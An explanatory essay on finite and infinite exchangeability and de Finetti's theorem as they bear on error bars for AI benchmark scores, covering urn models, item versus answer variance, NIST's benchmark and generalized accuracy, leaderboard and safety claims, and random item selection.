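# Finite and infinite exchangeability in AI evaluation: when predictions from an idealised population hold for the items actually run

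## Exchangeability, de Finetti's theorem and what changes when the sequence is finite

A benchmark is a list of test items that a model attempts and a grader marks. In the simplest kind, each item is marked pass or fail, and the score is the fraction of passes. Evaluators usually also want an error bar on the score, which requires a probability model that connects the items they ran to whatever else the score should describe. Most Bayesian models for this start from exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Around 1930, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable sequence that could continue without end behaves like repeated flips of a single coin of unknown bias. His theorem is the usual justification for treating benchmark items as coin flips, but benchmarks are finite, and the theorem can fail for finite sequences.

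### Two definitions of exchangeability

Write X₁ = 1 if the model passes the first item and X₁ = 0 if it fails, and likewise for the other items. The outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ are *exchangeable* when their joint probability stays the same under every reordering. With three items, for instance, the three ways of getting two passes must all have the same probability:

$$P(1,1,0)=P(1,0,1)=P(0,1,1)$$

Under exchangeability, the probability of a particular record depends only on s, the number of passes in it. An exchangeable model for 100 pass/fail items therefore takes 100 separate numbers to specify, compared with about 10³⁰ for a general probability model.

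An infinite sequence is *infinitely exchangeable* when the same symmetry holds at every length n. The finite and infinite definitions look almost alike, for example in McGill University's lecture notes *The de Finetti Representation Theorem*, and it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. If the items were independent in the evaluator's model, fifty results would not change the forecast for the fifty-first. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the dependence is informational, meaning that the evaluator can learn from each outcome about the others even if no item physically affects another. On their reading, exchangeability describes what somebody knows rather than the mechanism behind the data. Items can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty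 and still be exchangeable for an evaluator who has no idea which positions hold the hard ones. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, treats exchangeability more as the analyst's decision to ignore everything about a population except the values in the sample.

### De Finetti's theorem and the meaning of θ

For an infinitely exchangeable sequence of passes and fails, there is a probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

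$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{\,s}(1-\theta)^{\,n-s}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the record if each item were an independent flip of a coin with success rate θ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ. Statisticians call this average a mixture. It is equivalent to drawing θ once from μ, then flipping a coin with that success rate for every item. The unknown distribution of each flip is the sequence's *directing measure*, and for pass/fail items the single number θ describes it completely.

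Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's success rate θ is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability. The first item passes with probability 0.75. The first two both pass with probability (0.36 + 0.81)/2 = 0.585, so after one pass the probability of a second is 0.585/0.75 = 0.78. The outcomes are independent given θ, but the evaluator doesn't know θ, so each pass is evidence that it is 0.9.

In the theorem, θ is the limit of the observed pass fraction s/n as n grows without bound, and μ is the evaluator's distribution for that limit. A coin with a given bias has one definite long-run frequency, but Fortini and Petrone explain that the limit is random because nobody knows after a finite sample which coin is in play. Only the entire infinite sequence would settle it, and nobody observes that sequence. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this disqualified infinite sequences from discussions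 of real applications, as Vovk (2026) recounts in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*. De Finetti wanted probabilities for observable events and used parameters like θ only as a step towards them.

θ still has a meaning in terms of outcomes. The McGill University notes prove that, given n results, the forecast distribution of the average over the next m items converges to the posterior distribution of θ (μ updated on those results) as m grows. So a Bayesian error bar on θ is a forecast of the score on an unlimited supply of further items.

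### The Beta prior and the next item

The theorem does not specify μ. The common choice for pass/fail data is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) for two positive numbers a and b. Multiplying that density by θ^s(1 − θ)^(n−s), the probability of the record, adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + n − s. The numbers a and b therefore work like passes and fails that the evaluator counted before starting.

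The probability that the next item passes is the mean of the posterior, (a + s)/(a + b + n). With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, every success rate being equally plausible at the outset, and the prediction becomes

$$P(X_{n+1}=1\mid s)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{\,s+1}(1-\theta)^{\,n-s}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{\,s}(1-\theta)^{\,n-s}\,d\theta}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the rule of succession. After 70 passes in 100 items, it gives a probability of 71/102, or about 0.696, that the next item passes, which is close to the raw score of 0.70. After 10 passes in 10 items, it gives 11/12, whereas the raw score would give 1.

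In the first of these cases, the posterior for θ is Beta(71, 31), with a standard deviation of about 0.045, whether the 100 items were a sample from a much larger bank or the whole benchmark. This is correct for the long-run rate θ. But if the 100 items were the whole benchmark, the model's pass fraction on it is 0.70 with no uncertainty, which the Beta calculation does not reflect.

### Every finite exchangeable model is a mixture of urns

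Now suppose the evaluator's model covers N outcomes and nothing beyond them. N is the *horizon*, for instance the number of items in a bank. Let T be the number of items the model would pass if somebody ran all N. The evaluator doesn't know T, but can reason conditionally on it. Once T is fixed, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the T passes among the N positions equally probable. That is exactly the behaviour of an urn holding T balls marked "pass" and N − T marked "fail", from which someone draws balls one at a time without putting them back. Averaging over T gives the probability of any particular record of n results with s passes:

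$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\sum_{T}\frac{\binom{N-n}{T-s}}{\binom{N}{T}}\,P(T)$$

The fraction is the number of arrangements of the unseen passes that agree with the record, divided by the total number of arrangements. The sum runs over the values of T that the record allows. Every exchangeable law on N pass/fail outcomes has this form. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, prove that the weights P(T) are also unique.

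The finite theory also has a prior, but it is over a count. The urn is the item bank itself, with the model's result written on each item, so we don't need to imagine a larger population behind it. Rougier develops survey inference in the same way, with an electorate in place of the bank.

Some familiar results, including the rule of succession, can still hold when the sequence is finite. After s passes in n items, the forecast for the next item in any exchangeable model covering at least n + 1 items depends on two prior probabilities, those of s and s + 1 passes in n + 1 items. If the evaluator considers these equally probable, the predicted probability of a pass is exactly (s + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession. Rougier also bounds the error when they are unequal. If one is at most 1.2 times as probable as the other, the rule is off by at most 10 percentage points.

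De Finetti's theorem also follows from the urn formula as the urn grows. Suppose 70% of the balls in an urn are passes and we draw two. With 10 balls, both draws pass with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.467. With 100 balls, the probability is about 0.488. If we put the first ball back before drawing again, it is 0.490 for any urn size. As N grows with n fixed, removing a few balls matters less, so draws without replacement approach independent coin flips, and the distribution of T/N converges to μ. The argument requires an infinitely exchangeable sequence because N must grow without limit.

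### An urn that no mixture of coins can match

Take the smallest interesting case. An evaluator learns from a published summary that a model passed exactly one of two items, but not which one. The urn holds one pass and one fail, and the two orders are equally probable:

$$P(1,0)=P(0,1)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(1,1)=P(0,0)=0$$

Suppose exactly one of two items passes, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The two outcomes are exchangeable, since swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they are not a mixture of independent coin flips whose pass probability θ is drawn from a distribution μ. In such a mixture, the probability of two passes is the average of θ² over μ, which is zero only if θ is 0 with certainty. The probability of two fails is the average of (1 − θ)², which is zero only if θ is 1 with certainty. Both probabilities are zero in this example, so no such μ exists.

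A finite exchangeable model is *extendible* if it could be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence. The two-ball urn cannot be extended by even one item. Among three pass/fail outcomes, at least two must agree. If the three were exchangeable, every pair would have the same probability of agreeing, so that probability would be at least 1/3. In the two-ball urn, it is zero.

The formula can be rescued by allowing negative weights. With weight −1/2 on θ = 0, weight 2 on θ = 1/2 and weight −1/2 on θ = 1, the probability of two passes is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as it should be, and the probabilities of the other three records are also correct. Kerns and Székely prove that every finite exchangeable law has such a representation, with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. They use the signed weights as a prior and show that, under the usual regularity conditions, the posteriors still converge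 to the true value as data accumulate. Vovk calls the result a mathematical curiosity with no consequences for hypothesis testing. It is also hard to see how an evaluator could interpret a weight of −1/2 as a degree of belief that a model always fails.

The failure can also occur in realistic cases. Suppose the makers of a benchmark select 1,000 items so that a reference model passes exactly 500, then shuffle them. An exchangeable distribution can assign probability 1 to exactly 500 passes. Vovk puts the probability of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 independent flips of a single coin at no more than about 2.52%, whatever the coin's bias. Mixing coins with different biases cannot raise that maximum.

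Some finite models are compatible with coin flips. In the two-item example, if the evaluator knows nothing about the total, they might give 0, 1 and 2 passes a probability of 1/3 each. Two passes then have probability 1/3, which is the average of θ² under a uniform prior, and each mixed order has probability 1/6, the average of θ(1 − θ). This model covers only two items, but it can be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence. The theorem failed in the first version of the example because the evaluator had definite knowledge about the total.

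### The sign of the covariance

Covariance makes the same point in a form that is easy to compute. Take an urn with a fixed number of passes T among N balls. Let p = T/N, and let σ² = p(1 − p) be the variance of a single draw. If someone draws all N balls, the number of passes is T every time, so the sum of the outcomes has variance zero. That variance is also the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all equal by exchangeability. Writing c for the common covariance,

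$$0=N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=-\frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}$$

Each pass drawn leaves fewer passes in the urn, so the draws are negatively correlated. In the two-ball urn, σ² is 1/4 and the covariance is −1/4, which gives a correlation of −1. In an urn of 100 balls, the correlation is −1/99, or about −0.01.

A mixture of coin flips cannot produce this. Given θ, two outcomes are independent, so the expected value of X₁X₂ is the average of θ², and

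$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)=E[\theta^2]-(E[\theta])^2=\operatorname{Var}(\theta)\ge 0$$

In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.9, the covariance is 0.585 − 0.5625 = 0.0225, which is the variance of θ. Infinitely exchangeable outcomes are uncorrelated if the evaluator is certain of θ, and positively correlated otherwise.

Negative correlation also limits how many exchangeable outcomes a model can cover. The variance of a sum is never negative, so the correlation between any two of N exchangeable outcomes is at least −1/(N − 1). A model with correlation −0.01 can therefore cover at most 101 outcomes. (Kerns and Székely give 100, because they take the variance of the sum to be strictly positive.) An infinite exchangeable sequence must satisfy the inequality for every N, so its correlation cannot be negative.

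Usually the evaluator does not know T, and then both effects are present. The overall covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)=\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{T}{N}\right)-\frac{1}{N-1}\,E\!\left[\frac{T}{N}\left(1-\frac{T}{N}\right)\right]$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the contents of the urn, and the second comes from drawing without replacement. With a vague prior over T, the first term is much larger and the covariance is positive. The covariance is negative only when the evaluator already knows T quite precisely.

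A negative covariance therefore rules out extending a model's results to an infinite exchangeable sequence, but a positive covariance does not guarantee that such an extension exists. Suppose a model passes either none or exactly two of three items, each with probability 1/2. The covariance is 1/18. If the results could be extended, the probability of three passes would equal the average of θ³. Three passes never occur, so θ would have to be 0 with probability 1, which would make two passes impossible.

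### How the finite theory developed

Parts of the theory are older than de Finetti's work. In *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) trace exchangeable events to a paper that Jules Haag gave at the 1924 mathematical congress in Toronto, which included an incomplete proof of the representation theorem. Corrado Gini had already used the Beta calculation in 1911 to study the sex ratio at birth. Gini later headed the statistical institute in Rome where de Finetti worked until 1931. He held that probability is a frequency within a finite class of cases.

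De Finetti arrived at exchangeability independently of Haag. He presented the theorem at the congress in Bologna and published the full argument, which used Fourier methods, in a 1930 memoir. Aleksandr Khinchin gave the shorter proof, which uses urns, in 1932. De Finetti called such events "equivalent"; either George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet suggested the word "exchangeable". According to Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, the account that later Bayesians read began as lectures at the Institut Poincaré in Paris in 1935. The published version, de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), stated the theorem for numerical outcomes as well as for events. In 1969 he returned to the finite case and asked when an exchangeable sequence can be extended, and by how many steps. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe his approach as geometric.

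In *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (1977), Persi Diaconis used geometry to explain why the theorem fails for finite sequences. For two pass/fail items, the exchangeable laws form a triangle whose corners are the three possible two-ball urns (two fails, one of each, two passes). The coin-flip laws form a curve from the all-fail corner to the all-pass corner, bending towards the third corner without reaching it. Mixtures of coins fill the region between that curve and the straight edge joining its ends, which excludes the urn with one pass and one fail. Diaconis also showed that the theorem holds approximately for a short stretch of a long sequence, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the longer length. He and David Freedman extended this result beyond pass/fail outcomes in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) by measuring how far draws without replacement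 can differ from draws with replacement.

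## Deciding which population the score describes

In the urn of the previous section, each item had one fixed result, and running the item revealed it. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. An evaluator who has run an entire benchmark once therefore still has to decide which population the score describes.

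A benchmark score can describe just the recorded answers. If a model passed 99 of 198 items, its score is 50%, and there is no uncertainty to report. The score can also describe the fixed bank of N items, in which case it estimates the model's average probability of passing an item across the whole bank, including any items the evaluator didn't run. A second run would produce a somewhat different score, but it would estimate the same average. Or the score can describe a super-population, a hypothetical unlimited set of similar items from which we imagine the benchmark's items came. The score is 50% in all three cases, but the error bar can differ a lot.

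### Two sources of variance

Discussions of super-populations in AI evaluation usually start from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets an evaluator study the underlying skill rather than performance on those particular questions.

Here xᵢ is the probability that the model passes item i. The letter is Miller's, and its meaning here is different from that in the previous section, where x₁, …, xₙ were the recorded outcomes. The result of one attempt is xᵢ plus a random error εᵢ with mean zero. If xᵢ is 0.8, for example, the error is 0.2 when the model passes and −0.8 when it fails.

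Chance enters twice. It determines which items are in the benchmark, and then how the model answers them. If the evaluator runs n items k times each and averages everything, the two contributions add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{k}\right)$$

Here Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and σᵢ² is the variance of a single attempt at item i, which for a pass/fail item is xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). The unknown quantity that the score estimates is the mean of x over the super-population. This is the θ of de Finetti's theorem. More attempts per item shrink the answer variance, but the only way to shrink the contribution of Var(x) is to run more items. (Items that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, call for a further correction, clustered standard errors.)

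Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance from item selection "data noise" and the variance from answering "prediction noise". Rerunning a benchmark shows the prediction noise directly but not the data noise, because the questions stay the same. The evaluator has to infer the data noise from how much the items differ.

For the fixed bank, it doesn't matter how the items were chosen. Var(x) drops out of the formula, so the score's variance is the average answer variance divided by kN.

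### A bank of 198 items, all of them run

Suppose the bank has N = 198 items, the evaluator runs all of them, and the pass probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples. The variance of a uniform variable on this interval is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one attempt per item, the standard errors are

$$\text{bank: }\sqrt{\frac{1/6}{198}}\approx 0.029\qquad\qquad \text{super-population: }\sqrt{\frac{1/12+1/6}{198}}\approx 0.036$$

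With ten attempts per item, the 1/6 becomes 1/60 in both expressions. In percentage points:

| Attempts per item (k) | Standard error for the bank | Standard error for the super-population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

With more attempts, the error for the bank approaches zero, while the error for the super-population levels off at about 2.1 points. After ten attempts, the evaluator knows these 198 items well and would learn very little about other items from an eleventh.

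With ten attempts per item, treating the 1,980 answers as 1,980 separate items gives a standard error of 1.1 points, which is wrong for both targets. The correct standard error is twice as large for the super-population and slightly smaller for the bank.

With one attempt per item, the two variances add up to 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. A single attempt at a randomly drawn item passes with some overall probability p, so its outcome has variance p(1 − p), however the difficulty varies from item to item. The usual error bar, √(p(1 − p)/n), is therefore right for the super-population but, in this case, 22% too wide for the bank. The evaluator can't compute the narrower error bar from a single run, because one pass on an item doesn't show whether the model passes it always or half the time. Separating the two variances takes at least two attempts at some of the items, or data from earlier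 runs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, instead of repeating the run, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, the model in Miller's true/false example always gives its more probable answer, so every pass probability is 0 or 1 and Var(x) triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The error for the bank of 198 would fall to zero after a single run, but the error for the super-population would stay at 3.6 points however often the evaluator repeated it. Ten attempts at the normal temperature bring the super-population error down to 2.2 points.

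### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which has separate measures of performance for the bank and the super-population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. They evaluate 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

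NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the error bars on GPQA-Diamond. The simple method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this produces intervals that are much too wide. For generalized accuracy, the intervals are valid, and running more trials per item narrows them. The point estimates hardly differ between methods. Intervals for generalized accuracy must also account for the selection of items, so they are wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

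The 198-item example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models attempt every item ten times, and one scores 4 points higher. Both have uniformly spread pass probabilities, with a correlation of 0.5 between them because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. For the bank, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. For the super-population, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval runs from about −0.8 to 8.8. The evaluator can be confident that the leading model is better on these 198 items, but not on items like them.

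Miller calculates the smallest gap an evaluator would detect 80% of the time in this setting. Going from one attempt per question to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (These figures use 1/9 for the variance of the difference in pass probabilities. A correlation of 0.5 actually gives 1/12, which lowers them to 12.9 and 6.8.) If the evaluator only cares about the questions in the bank, the corresponding figures are 11.5 and 3.6 points, so extra attempts help this evaluator far more.

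How much the choice of target population matters depends on the comparison. Wang measured both kinds of noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models answer the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half of that from prediction noise. With one attempt per item, the error bar for the super-population is then at most about 12% wider than the one for the bank. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about one sixth of that from prediction noise, so the two error bars differ by less than 2% with one attempt per item. The choice of population matters more as evaluators run more attempts per item. After 36 attempts per item in the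 SWE-bench Verified comparison, the two kinds of noise would be equal, and the error bar for the super-population would be about 40% wider.

The balance also varies between tasks. Keller and colleagues estimate it with generalized linear mixed models, regressions that can give each question its own difficulty and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. These regressions need extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check, but they give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each question fairly consistently on "Penguins in a Table" and less consistently on "Formal Fallacies", where accuracy differed less between questions. A model that scored 83% on both in a single run would get the same simple error bar for the same number of questions. Repeated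 attempts would narrow it more on Formal Fallacies, because more of the variance there comes from differing answers to the same question.

### Does the super-population mean anything?

No experiment could establish generalized accuracy exactly, and statisticians have argued about such quantities for a century. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, interpreted data as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population. According to *Plato's Cave*, a discussion of Fisher's terminology, a referee's query led him in 1925 to define that population as "the conceptual resultant of the conditions we are studying". In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter considers the population more of a thought experiment than an objective reality.

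De Finetti held that somebody should be able, at least in theory, to verify a hypothesis about a parameter by experiment (Bassetti, 2008, *Quantitative comparisons between finitary posterior distributions and Bayesian posterior distributions*). An average over N outcomes meets this condition because someone could observe all of them, but the limit of that average as N grows may not. Statisticians call this general outlook predictivism. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) quotes Dennis Lindley's slogan for it, that statisticians should concentrate "not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters", meaning observable outcomes rather than parameters like θ.

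Strictly applied, the demand also rules out benchmark accuracy, because the probability xᵢ that a model passes item i is a long-run frequency over infinitely many attempts at that item. A consistent predictivist would accept the recorded answers, and forecasts of the score on a fixed number of further runs, but would be as suspicious of xᵢ as of θ.

In *A note on extendibility and predictivistic inference in finite populations*, Iglesias, Loschi and colleagues (2009) want to keep a finite population "closed", with no unobservable quantities in the model. Their main argument is that no super-population can reproduce some reasonable opinions about a finite population. Suppose an evaluator rules out zero passes among N items and considers every total from 1 to N equally probable. As with the two-ball urn, no distribution for θ can reproduce this mild opinion, because zero passes are impossible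 only if θ is certainly 1, in which case every item would pass.

I don't think this counts for much against super-populations in evaluation.

An evaluator could get exactly the same probabilities for the total by starting with a uniform distribution for θ and then conditioning on the model having passed at least one item. Iglesias and colleagues themselves accept a super-population when it makes the calculation easier.

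One defence of the infinite population is that it approximates a very large finite one. If an evaluator uses the 198 items, with ten attempts each, to forecast the model's score on new items from the same source, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the forecast is about 4.2 points for 198 new items. For 10,000 new items it is 2.3, close to the super-population figure of 2.2. Bassetti, who shares de Finetti's worry about unobservable parameters, still finds infinite exchangeability attractive because it makes the calculations so much simpler. But the approximation works only if the items of interest greatly outnumber the items run. When the evaluator has run the whole bank and cares only about the bank, the standard error is 0.9 points, so the super-population figure is much too large.

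The other defence is that there is no other way to talk about skill. Wang argues that evaluators care about the underlying ability except in a few cases where only the specific questions matter, such as a driving test with published questions or an attempt on an important open problem. A model that had memorised all 198 answers would score 100% on the benchmark, but nobody would call that a skill. Predictivists can reply that a claim about skill is a forecast about further items, and that specifying how many items doesn't weaken the claim. Fortini and Petrone take a moderate position. They warn that the language of independent draws can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists, but they still regard inference about parameters as a core problem.

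Part of the dispute is about probability in general. In his 1974 preface (reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist Part III*), de Finetti compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. Spiegelhalter concludes from de Finetti's theorem that we should act as if objective chances existed. Costa (2026) objects in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that for de Finetti, probability was the logic of coherent belief, not a useful fiction. Schwarz (2025) says in *De Finetti’s Gambit* that de Finetti's account of chance is popular in some quarters of statistics and philosophy but not widely accepted. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this, because the error bars are the same either way.

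In practice, it is hard to say which items are "similar". Economists face a version of this problem when their data cover few units, such as states or industries. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, describe a revival of methods for explicitly finite populations, which base their probabilities on a known randomisation, such as treatment assignment, instead of an imaginary draw of units. Benchmark makers usually write or select their items, so there may have been no random draw. Difficulty labels don't necessarily identify similar items either. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. A second set of questions with the same mix of labels could therefore be noticeably harder or easier for a model. *Your Benchmark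 Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats each benchmark as a finite distribution over difficulty and uses this to formalise mismatches and gaps in coverage.

The predictivist wording seems the better habit because it describes a population that somebody could check. If the population is "the next 10,000 support requests from our customers", readers can easily see when the benchmark items look nothing like it.

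### Leaderboards, procurement and safety claims

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguished enumerative studies, which lead to action on the material studied, from analytic studies, which lead to action on the process that produced it. Sampling a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing varieties of wheat to decide what to plant is analytic. Deming's test for choosing between these targets is whether a 100% sample would settle the question. It does for an enumerative question, within the limits of the method of measurement, but is still inconclusive for an analytic one. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, had already made this point about national censuses, which are complete as a count of the population on one date but only a sample when the purpose is to generalise or to decide on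 action.

The population a leaderboard score describes depends on what the ranking is for. If a competition awards a prize for the highest score on one run, the recorded answers determine the winner. If the leaderboard ranks models by how well they do on that benchmark, the target is benchmark accuracy, and repeated runs can show which model is ahead even when the gap is small. Most readers probably take a ranking to mean that one model is better at mathematics or coding, which is a claim about generalized accuracy. Wang gives an extreme example in which two models answer the same 100 true/false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions, but the result is very weak evidence about ability because the number correct would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another.

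Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the population view to published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The largest of the three was 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only total scores, and expects that matching the models' answers question by question could reduce the number of non-significant gaps but not increase it. The ranking still correctly shows which models scored higher on those questions.

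Procurement is usually analytic, because the buyer will use the model on tasks that don't exist yet. The appropriate target is then generalized accuracy over a super-population of the buyer's own future tasks, which may differ from the benchmark's. But a firm that wants to classify a fixed archive of 40,000 contracts has a finite bank, and could test the model on a random sample from it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, lists procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports, and the guide begins with defining the objectives of an evaluation. A Princeton comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. It argued that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and pointed to field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and deployment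 results. A wider error bar for the super-population does not cover that gap, because it only allows for chance variation in which items are drawn from the same source.

For safety claims, the target depends on whether the evaluator claims that a model can do something dangerous or that it will not. One recorded success is enough to show that a model can, for example, write a working exploit. But a claim that it will not do so, or will do so only rarely, also covers prompts that nobody has written yet. Even generalized accuracy may be too weak to support that claim, because it is an average over similar items, while an attacker looks for the prompts on which the model does worst.

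Deming thought no statistical method could extrapolate beyond the conditions of a test. He quoted a large airline's letter promising that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. After that letter, he required the subject-matter expert to specify the range of stresses in advance and to explain that the results would be valid only within it. Someone running a safety evaluation would likewise name the kinds of prompts, tools and users it covers. Any claim beyond that range has to rest on knowledge of the model and how people will use it.

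## Checking that the items are exchangeable and could continue without end

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 items from a bank of 2,000. The evaluator can draw conclusions about the other 1,800 only if the 200 are exchangeable with them. Estimating θ, the success rate on an unlimited supply of similar items, also requires the bank to be extendible, meaning that it could be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence.

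Either condition can hold without the other. A random sample from a bank with a fixed composition is exchangeable with the rest of the bank, but the bank may not be extendible. Items hand-picked from the output of a program may not be exchangeable, even if the program can generate items forever. Evaluators can secure exchangeability by the way they choose items, but extendibility depends on how the bank was built.

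### Random selection from the bank

Write y₁, …, y_N for the results the model would get on the N items in their published order. They can follow any pattern at all. If the evaluator shuffles the items and runs the first n, every ordered selection of n different items has the same probability:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)\cdots(N-n+1)}$$

Swapping two positions in the shuffled order therefore leaves the joint probability of the results unchanged. This is true for every possible set of y values, so it also holds for an evaluator who doesn't know them. The exchangeability comes from the random number generator, so the evaluator doesn't need an opinion about how difficulty varies across the bank.

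Without the shuffle, running only the first items in the published order can give a very misleading score. If a bank of 200 items is sorted from easy to hard, and the model's pass probability falls steadily from 1 to 0, the average over the bank is 50%. But the first 50 items average about 87.5%, and the usual 95% interval around that score runs from roughly 78% to 97%. An evaluator who didn't know about the sorting might sincerely judge the items exchangeable and still badly overestimate the model's average over the bank.

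Common evaluation software makes random selection easy. The lm-evaluation-harness page *entry points* describes an option that takes a list of item numbers for each task, so an evaluator can supply a random draw. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes a function that shuffles the items and can limit their number. The shuffle has to come before the limit, because shuffling the first 200 items of a sorted file only changes the order in which they run. A fixed random seed is fine, provided nobody tried several seeds and kept the one with the best score. If the evaluator drops items that crash or time out, the remaining items are no longer a random draw, since long or difficult items probably crash more often.

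When someone else chose the order, the evaluator can at least test for drift. Suppose a model passes 35 of the first 50 items and 20 of the last 50. If all orders of these 100 results were equally probable, the first half would contain 27.5 passes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A gap at least this large would occur in about one in 200 shuffles, so position very likely matters. But finding no drift would provide little evidence about items that were never run.

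### Curated subsets and items seen in training

Some evaluators deliberately choose a small subset to represent the bank better than a random draw of the same size would. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, report that 100 curated items are enough to estimate a model's score on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU accurately. Curated items are not exchangeable with the ones left out, because evaluators chose them for their differences from the rest. The estimate may still be good, but its error bar has to come from evidence from other models that the curation method works.

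This is a weakness when the new model is unlike the earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of this kind on 19 benchmarks. Their predictions were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used to develop the method, which is the usual situation when a laboratory tests its latest model. Taking a random sample and predicting the missing results by regression beat most of the alternatives. In experiments for *MINCE* (2026), a method for deciding how many items to keep, uniform random selection stayed about as close to the full score as stratified selection or selection by clusters of similar text, once the subset was large enough. Random selection also gives an error bar that doesn't depend on earlier models, so it seems the better default.

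Training data can also break exchangeability. If half of a bank is public and a model has memorised that half, its results there poorly predict its results on the private half. If the model has seen the entire bank, a random sample of items still correctly predicts its score on the whole bank, but those items are no longer exchangeable with new ones.

Exchangeability provides a test for this kind of leak. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability a language model assigns to the text of a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the order is arbitrary and the model never saw the benchmark, the published order should not tend to get a higher probability than the shuffled ones. The test detected leaks in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and in test sets of only 1,000 examples. An audit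 of four public models found little evidence of widespread contamination. The test relies on the model having memorised the published order, so it could miss a model that saw the same items in a different order.

### Partial exchangeability

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or many variants of one template. When a model passes one question about a passage, an evaluator who takes the groups into account learns more about the other questions on that passage than about questions elsewhere. Swapping single items between groups changes the joint probability, so the results are not exchangeable for this evaluator.

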